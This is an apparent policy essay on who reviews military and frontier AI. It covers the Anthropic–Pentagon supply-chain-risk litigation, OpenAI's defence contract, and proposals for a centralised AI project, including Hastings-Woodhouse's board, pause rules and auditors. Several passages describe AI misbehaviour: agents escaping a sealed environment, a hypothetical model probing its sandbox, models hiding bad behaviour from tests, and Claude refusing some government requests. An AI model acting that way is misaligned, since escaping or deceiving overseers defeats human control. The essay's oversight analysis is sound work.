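American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser limits than the public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Anthropic's terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in place.

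In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for three months. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that could sabotage or spy on government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

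Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out.

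Anthropic filed two suits because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had applied a statute aimed at saboteurs beyond its scope. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

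The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a broader statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. It also rejected the retaliation claim. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissenting view that a company that openly enforces limits it has disclosed to the buyer is not the kind of risk the statute covers.

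Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the D.C. ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

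### Who should decide what is allowed?

The Pentagon's argument is about democracy as much as military need. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, if the law on surveillance is too weak, Congress should fix it, and a company that imposes its own stricter rule is making policy for the whole country. Financial Express reported that Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at".

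A commander also needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, notes that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, the military might have to check a contract in the middle of an operation.

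Anthropic's best argument is based on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On this view, Anthropic is better compared to an aircraft maker that warns the air force not to fly above a certain speed. Anthropic also thought that existing surveillance law was not written for AI, which can extract far more information from data the government already holds. The Pentagon also did not have to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

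The two limits should be judged differently. The limit on autonomous weapons is close to a safety finding because it depends on how often the model makes mistakes, and tests could show that the limit is out of date. The limit on surveillance depends much more on what a government ought to do to its citizens. The Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide is stronger here, but this is also where the public has the most reason to want a check on those officials.

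### Can a contract serve as a safety review?

A developer that tests its model and finds it unreliable for some purpose can forbid that purpose in its contract, which also warns the buyer. But the developer needs to know whether the buyer complies, and Anthropic mostly could not find out. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not see them. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

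*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters on them, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the lines. Such a setup is considerably better than relying on a promise that nobody can check.

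However, the contract language is weaker than the red lines. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, and that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. The argument about on-device models is reasonable for a drone that has lost its connection, but a cloud model could still help choose the drone's targets before takeoff.

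Outsiders cannot answer the question because the amended contract's "System Oversight" section is completely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which could include one.

The buyer can also push for a model that refuses fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the statement hours later.

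A supplier that objects has one main sanction, ending the contract, which costs it money and may let a rival take its place. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its three main competitors signed follow-up deals. The D.C. ruling adds to the business risk, because a supplier that openly builds limits into a model now risks a designation that also shuts it out of other companies' defence work. Contract terms also barely cover loss of control or theft of the weights, which can happen even when every user obeys the law. Contract terms are a useful addition to a safety review, but they can't replace it because the supplier has too much at stake to act as the reviewer.

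### From a safety report to a classified network

Suppose OpenAI finishes a new model, and the Pentagon wants a version for analysts who study possible military targets. OpenAI first tests the model for dangerous capabilities and publishes a safety report. The company's leaders can refuse to release it. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, might examine it too, but developers give the government access voluntarily.

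The analysts read about killings and weapons all day, so the public version of the model might refuse some of their requests. OpenAI therefore trains a modified version. OpenAI's published report describes the original model, and the new training may have changed more than the refusals. OpenAI's safety researchers could repeat the tests on the modified version, and its executives could decline to deliver it if the results were bad. The public would probably not hear about the new tests or the decision.

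CDAO then decides whether to buy the modified version, and Michael or Hegseth can also reject it. A security official must authorise the system before it goes on a classified network. This official can refuse, but mainly considers whether the system could leak secrets or let in an intruder, so a secure model that gives terrible advice might well pass.

Next, CDAO or the analysts' unit tests the model on realistic tasks, and either could reject it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could also designate the model for oversight and examine it, and would then report to Congress.

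Once the model is in use, an analyst might ask it to rank 40 buildings by how likely they are to be weapons stores. A commander can ignore the ranking, and a military lawyer can advise against a strike. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because a person gives the order. OpenAI's filters might flag the request, and its cleared staff could object inside the company, but secrecy rules would stop them from describing the case in public.

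When OpenAI has a better model a few months later, the Pentagon will want it quickly because of Hegseth's 30-day target. Everyone who could have refused the previous model will have less time to examine this one.

### The six questions

1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** The president appoints the under secretaries and the test director with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. Hegseth oversees CDAO through Michael. The suppliers choose their own safety staff.
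2. **Who pays them?** The Pentagon pays its own reviewers, and Hegseth could halve the test office's staff by memo. The suppliers pay theirs, partly with money from the contracts.
3. **What may they see?** Pentagon reviewers can see how the military uses a model but may depend on the developer for its training and test records. Suppliers have the opposite problem. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, while OpenAI says that it can check for violations.
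4. **Do they have the expertise?** The Pentagon knows a great deal about testing weapons, and the developers know their models. Few people know both, and the test office lost about half its staff in 2025.
5. **Can they stop work?** Hegseth and his senior officials can. The test director can withhold approval of a test plan but cannot veto a deployment. A supplier can refuse to sell or can end its contract, after which the Pentagon may turn to a competitor.
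6. **Who learns their findings?** Mostly the Pentagon. The test director reports to Congress on the programmes the office covers, and Congress should hear about waivers for autonomous weapons. The public has learned most of what it knows about these contracts from lawsuits and the companies' own statements.

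## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Some people want the US government to go much further and run frontier AI development itself, as a centralised project. They often compare this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States has not set up such a project, so the proposals are the only evidence of how its safety review might work, and most of them contain little on the subject.

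### A single American project

The best-known version of the idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would take over AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. He thought the AI companies would probably join a venture with the government rather than be seized, and would work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he clearly preferred it to leaving superintelligence to start-ups.

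Aschenbrenner trusted the constitution's checks and balances and the military chain of command to restrain the project better than anything restrains the head of an AI company. He may be right about who should be in command, but someone would still have to examine each model before the project trained a more powerful one, and he did not propose a separate body to do it.

Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a similar idea. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies and top priority for their supplies, but attached no safety conditions. Because it defined the programme's purpose as winning a race, any reviewer who paused the work would be obstructing that purpose.

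Energy Secretary Chris Wright also made the comparison, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks critique of nuclear analogies. But Wright's Genesis Mission is far from a centralised project because it mostly uses models that companies built.

### An international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a plan for several democracies to share control of an AGI project. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea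 and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the organisation's permission to train any other model using more than 10^27 calculations.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the company, deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting a training run or resuming one after a pause. The United States could therefore apparently restart a run on its own, provided this complied with the organisation's responsible scaling policy (a set of rules tying further development to safety measures), which members would have approved by a two-thirds vote.

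The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix is weaker still, because it omits the requirement that six founders agree. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later investors, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and the treaty counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, and could pass a major decision alone. The omission is presumably an oversight, and MacAskill warns that many of his specifics will be wrong.

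His physical safeguards are more impressive. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required two-thirds of the founders to agree. An American president could ignore a lost vote more easily than use the model without the other founders' shares of the weights.

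MacAskill designed these safeguards mainly to stop the United States from seizing AGI for itself. They might also stop a dangerous model. But he does not name an independent safety reviewer, so a foreign leader would need other experts to explain when to use the switch. Still, governments that don't fully trust each other have a reason to look for problems that a single sponsor might prefer to overlook.

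### Shares in the companies

Other proposals would keep the existing AI companies and give the government a stake in them. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that his planned bill would transfer that share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others to a sovereign wealth fund. The government would receive voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The government could "block decisions" it considered bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the plan.

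President Trump was interested too. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) describes preliminary talks between senior officials and AI companies about the companies giving up shares voluntarily. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually happens by degrees, through shares, subsidies, government contracts and control over computing power, and that by this definition it has already begun. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) demanded nationalisation outright, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Sam Altman has long thought that AGI might be better as a government project, though he considered this unlikely on the current path.

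A government with seats on OpenAI's board would probably hear about an alarming test result much earlier than it does now, and under the Sanders plan it could block the model's release. But unlike an ordinary regulator, it would also own half of OpenAI, so a long delay could cost the public fund billions of dollars. Kalash suggests that governments could take small non-voting stakes, which would create a milder conflict of interest but give them no power to stop anything.

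### Legal routes

A president who wanted a centralised project quickly might start by using the Defense Production Act to claim most of the country's AI chips. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this, but doubts it would be feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The alternatives need more cooperation. Aschenbrenner's joint venture could use ordinary defence contracts if the companies were willing. Sanders's proposal would need a new law to take the shares, and MacAskill's would need a treaty and laws to implement it.

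How a project is created affects who reviews it. If the president creates it alone, it begins with only the reviewers the president wants. If it requires a law, Congress can insist on an outside board as a condition of passing it. Congress would have some influence even over a project that began without it, because the project would be very expensive and most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. But it will be much easier for lawmakers to require an outside reviewer before the project starts than after it has produced something the president considers vital to national security.

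### Why one project might be safer

The best argument for centralisation is that competition between companies makes it hard for any of them to pause development. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as an open admission of the problem. A centralised project would have one set of stopping rules and no domestic competitor to exploit a pause.

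Combining US companies' chips in a single project might also put the United States further ahead of China, and it could use some of that lead for safety work. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A single project should also be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer separate security systems and more government help.

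Centralisation could also make the reviewers' work easier. Few people can judge whether a safety case for a frontier model is any good. If several companies are training such models, those people have to divide their time and negotiate access with each company. A centralised project could gather many of them on a single board.

Another argument is democratic. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since one person can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful launch order. The head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that all developers need binding rules, a more modest remedy than combining them into one project.

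### Why it might be more dangerous

A centralised project would also leave one group of people in control of the most powerful AI in the country. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this danger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Rival companies currently have the expertise to notice when a competitor's system is unsafe and a commercial reason to point it out. They also publish safety research, partly to look more responsible than each other. If the government merged them, few outsiders could tell whether the project's models were safe, or whether somebody had secretly trained a model to be loyal to one person.

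The government could add checks and balances, such as limits on what the project may do and requirements to publish its risk assessments. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would be as strong as competition, because a company has to compete to survive, whereas a government can abandon a policy when it becomes inconvenient. They have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power.

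Secrecy would make this worse. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that governments will tighten their control over frontier AI because the security risks are real, but fears they will give that control to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". A writer for Common Dreams points out that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Today a worried employee can resign from an AI company, criticise it in public and perhaps join another. If a classified project had a monopoly, its employees could still resign, but criticising it in public might be a crime and no other employer would offer the same work.

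China's response is the hardest part to predict. Hadshar and Davidson think that an American project would probably prompt China to accelerate and to try harder to steal the weights, so the project might not extend the American lead. A president who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically harder to pause. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts a warning from Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. The physicist Max Tegmark called an AGI race "a suicide race" in response to the commission's 2024 proposal.

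Adam Thierer objects to any form of government ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials in charge of AI would have to choose which firms and technical methods deserved support. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulations instead. His main concern is innovation, but his argument also applies to safety. Officials who had committed the project to one method would find it hard to admit later that it was unsafe, and there might be no other American project trying a different one.

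The nuclear comparison hides some of these difficulties. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the atomic project, supervised it and understood the science. Most AI expertise is in companies. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), complains that the analogy gives a sanitised picture of a danger that grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. If a government took over this work, both it and its reviewers would at first depend on the companies' staff to explain it.

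Gibbons finds another weakness, which concerns what the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning that nuclear weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. AI models are much harder to guard because companies make money by distributing them as widely as possible. A centralised project could solve that by keeping its models secret. But AI agents, unlike warheads, can escape on their own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did from an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

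Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, though they are very unsure. People disagree about centralisation partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which they describe as lower than many estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping in time.

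They also suggest a compromise in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models. This looks better for safety review than a government monopoly, because the projects would have common stopping rules and the government would still be reviewing work other than its own. However, Congress would have to regulate AI companies far more strictly than it has so far.

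### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a Manhattan Project for AI less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She recommends seven safety features: a reporting system, rules for pausing, a board, audit and risk monitoring, an intelligence and planning division, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for automated research. Throughout, she wants the project's leaders to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely.

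The reporting system would start with technical staff because they would usually notice trouble first. They would report on the three triggers described earlier, and each report would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk monitors. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping, to give the leadership some warning.

Urgent reports would go through a system like CRITIC, which the US government has used since 1959 to rush critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The National Security Agency could run the new version and send each report to all recipients at once. This would help prevent any single official from withholding bad news, although the agency answers to the president.

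A dissent channel would handle slower-moving concerns, such as an engineer's belief that a safety method is failing. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. At the commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. In her version, the internal auditors could form the panel, a surrogate could speak for an employee who wanted anonymity, and the employee could appeal. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas managers can file an ordinary complaint without acting on it.

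Hastings-Woodhouse would also strengthen whistleblower law. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer may be unable to show that an AI risk is specific enough. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

#### Stopping and starting

Under one proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, who would stop it without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and whoever held it would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

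A malicious or mistaken employee could misuse the power to call a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making the first halt short and requiring more senior approval to extend it. The employee might have to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. She also considers letting junior staff only request a pause, but worries that a model might become dangerous before anyone had reviewed the request. The one-hour halt seems the better choice, since a false alarm would do little harm compared with letting a model become dangerous.

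The president could also order a halt. The data centres would not be connected to outside networks, so the order would go through the same colleague.

The technical team would present safety cases at four checkpoints: before the first and largest stage of training, after that stage, before internal use, and before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power. Each safety case would include a plan for emergencies after deployment. The board would set the acceptable level of risk, perhaps with a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for other dangers. The project would wait if the team could not make a convincing case, even if only because the science did not exist yet.

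#### The board

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians with technical expertise on the board. She points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees DOE's nuclear weapons sites, as examples of how to appoint them. The president nominates up to five members of the safety board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law also requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

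Her board would be more powerful than the nuclear safety board, whose recommendations DOE can reject. An act of Congress would let it approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power and using a model for particular kinds of research. It could also order the technical teams to report to it. Minor, reversible decisions would need only a simple majority, while using a new model internally or resuming a paused training run would need a supermajority.

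The board would have authority over technical safety but not strategy. It could halt a model, for example, but not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this limit partly because a board with wider powers would itself concentrate power, though she admits the boundary is blurry.

Her plan does not specify how the president or Congress could remove a member, how long members would serve, or who would pay for the board and its staff. It also does not define a supermajority. With five members, a three-fifths supermajority would require three votes, the same as a simple majority, while two-thirds would require four. Congress would have to settle these details, some of which could determine whether the board was independent.

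#### Auditors, risk monitors and the remaining features

Two teams below the board would monitor the project from inside. Internal auditors would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. For example, a test might seem to show that a model had improved when the model had instead learned to hide its bad behaviour from the test.

The Pentagon's inspector general could audit the project if it were a defence contract, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the technical knowledge. She suggests that the government designate a special inspector general, as it has for other large programmes such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. An inspector general can demand records and hear from whistleblowers. The Pentagon must send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that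 would endanger national security.

A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome before every checkpoint and forecast several steps ahead. Its members would not help decide whether to continue, so they would have less reason to skew their estimates. The estimates could still be badly wrong, because experts disagree widely about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Putting them in writing would make it harder for the board to claim later that nobody had warned it.

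The intelligence and planning division would track China's progress and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights, threats of war and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping it separate from the teams building AGI, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

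Another group, perhaps at a DOE laboratory, would develop ways to verify that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. This work would be less secret than the main project, so other countries could help. Finally, the board would have to approve a plan for using AI to do AI research. If models made research 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on the speed-up.

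### A halted training run

Suppose Congress creates the project with a five-member board and defines a supermajority as two-thirds, so four members must agree. The project is six weeks into training its largest model when a junior engineer reads the records of a routine test. They show that the model has been looking, without being asked, for weaknesses in the software that separates it from the rest of the data centre.

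She calls the designated colleague, who stops the run. Her manager may be furious, but he cannot prevent it. Within an hour, she has sent her reasons to the auditors and risk monitors. They find her concern credible, and by morning the board and the White House also know about it. The design works very well up to this point. In a typical organisation, the engineer might have mentioned the problem to her manager, who might have put off discussing it until the run finished.

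The technical team then retrains the model on a small set of examples. The behaviour disappears, and the team prepares a safety case for resuming. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against such hasty fixes because they can teach a model to hide what it was doing. The auditors make the same point to the board, and the risk monitors raise their estimate of a loss of control. Three board members vote to resume and two vote against, which is not enough to restart the run.

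Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would require a supermajority to resume training, but also more senior approval the longer a pause lasts. If the board cannot agree either to resume training or to extend the pause, the project could argue that the pause has expired. Congress would need to state plainly in the law that a halted run stays halted until the board approves resuming it.

The president now wants the run resumed because an intelligence report suggests that China is two months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would give the president unilateral power to stop training but no power to restart it. She keeps the intelligence division separate from the builders, so the report should be more reliable than one from the technical team. However, she suggests placing that division in the Pentagon, whose leaders answer to the president and may know what he wants to hear.

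He could first try to change the vote. If he can lawfully dismiss board members, he might fire the two who voted against him. The remaining three votes would be enough if Congress bases the supermajority on members in office. If Congress bases it on all five seats, he would also need the Senate to confirm at least one new member who agreed with him. Or he could wait for a term to end, if members have terms.

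The president might claim that overruling the board is a strategic decision, since the board has assessed the technical risk but only an elected president can weigh it against the risk of losing to China. This is a serious argument, and some board members may agree with it. But if it were enough to overrule them, the board would lose its authority in the situation it exists for. Congress could help by making the acceptable level of risk binding on the president as well as on the project.

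The president could also order the staff to turn the machines back on. That would break the law, and the designated colleague might refuse, but the president could find someone else, since the project's staff and guards work for the executive branch or its contractors. The board would have no guards of its own. It could go to court or appeal to Congress, but the training run might finish before either acted.

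A version of MacAskill's divided weights might close part of this gap. If the project encrypted the half-trained model and the board held one piece of the key, the president could not resume this run without the board's help. He could still order the project to start from scratch, but that would delay him by six weeks.

The public might not know about any of this. The project would be classified, so board members could not discuss the vote publicly, and the inspector general's next report might be months away. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal doesn't require anyone to tell Congress immediately when a president defies the board. The engineer's managers could not lawfully punish her for the halt, but the executive branch could withdraw her security clearance and give another reason.

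If the president accepted the board's decision, the run would stay off and the system would work as Hastings-Woodhouse intended. Her design protects very well against careless managers, frightened employees and bad news that never reaches the top. But if a president were determined to proceed, the board would depend on Congress, the courts and staff willing to disobey.

### The six questions

These answers apply to Hastings-Woodhouse's board unless they name another proposal.

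1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** On the nuclear model, the president would nominate members and the Senate would confirm them. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves removal open. MacAskill would have member governments choose the representatives who vote, and neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission proposed a separate reviewer.
2. **Who pays them?** Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify this. Congress could give the board its own budget, but if the money came through the project, the sponsor could squeeze it.
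3. **What may they see?** The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site, and it would receive urgent reports at the same time as the president. This is better access than reviewers have in the Genesis Mission or the Pentagon's contracts.
4. **Do they have the expertise?** The law could require it, and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research could supply candidates. The project might already have drafted many of the best-qualified people.
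5. **Can they stop work?** Yes, in law. The board could refuse to let training begin, continue or resume, but it would have no physical means of enforcing a refusal. MacAskill's founding governments would have kill switches, while under the Sanders plan the government could block decisions at companies it half owned.
6. **Who learns their findings?** The board, the auditors, the risk monitors and senior officials would share the main reports. Congress would receive some of the findings through an inspector general, and the public would see whatever the government did not consider too sensitive to release.

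## How the US nuclear programme came to be reviewed from outside

Hastings-Woodhouse based her board partly on the bodies that oversee American nuclear work. From 1942, the people who built atomic weapons also judged whether their work was safe. Civilian reactors did not get a separate regulator until 1975. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons sites but gave it no power to stop anything. By August 2026, four of the board's five seats were empty and the Department of Energy was refusing to show it some documents.

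### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make the surrounding air hot enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from fusion might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction could in principle spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the design work, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later called that outcome "the ultimate catastrophe", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

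Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, thought from the start that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller asked Emil Konopinski to work through the details, and in 1946 the two men and a colleague set out the argument in report LA-602. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses energy as radiation. Where a value was unknown, the report used one that made ignition more likely. For example, it assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they collided.

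Even on these assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. At a little over 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The authors concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, and asked for more work on it.

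The first atomic test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. The scientists had satisfied themselves by then, but a reviewer could not have read the finished report until the following year.

The project had no independent reviewer with the power to stop it. Compton could have refused to continue in 1942. By the time of the test, General Leslie Groves ran the project and answered to the Secretary of War and the president. Any of these men could have stopped it, but they all wanted the bomb. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have given up if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. LA-602 contains no such probability. If Compton did set that limit, he set it on behalf of everyone on Earth, and almost none of them knew about the project.

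The scientists took the question seriously and got the right answer, so self-review worked in that case. It worked less well for Castle Bravo, Los Alamos's 1954 hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody had asked outside reviewers to check the work, though they might have made the same mistake.

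### One agency with two jobs

In 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the nuclear programme from the army. The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons and decided whether its own plants were safe. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it.

The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of scientists and engineers who mostly worked outside the agency, reviewed plans for new reactors. The committee could question a company's calculations and advise against a site, but the AEC made the decision.

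In 1956, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The committee reported that it did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded the next year by writing the committee into law and requiring it to review every application for a power reactor in a public report. Its advice still did not bind the commission. (The Detroit reactor opened, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt.)

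The AEC's two jobs caused more trouble as the industry grew. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the government's own laboratories said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work as well as the commission assumed. Critics argued that an agency committed to nuclear power could not judge such doubts fairly.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and moved the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a licence or order a plant to shut down. The AEC's other work, including nuclear weapons, went to a research and development agency that became part of DOE in 1977. The conflict of interest was one reason for the split. Another was that, after the oil crisis of 1973, Congress and the White House wanted a single agency for energy research.

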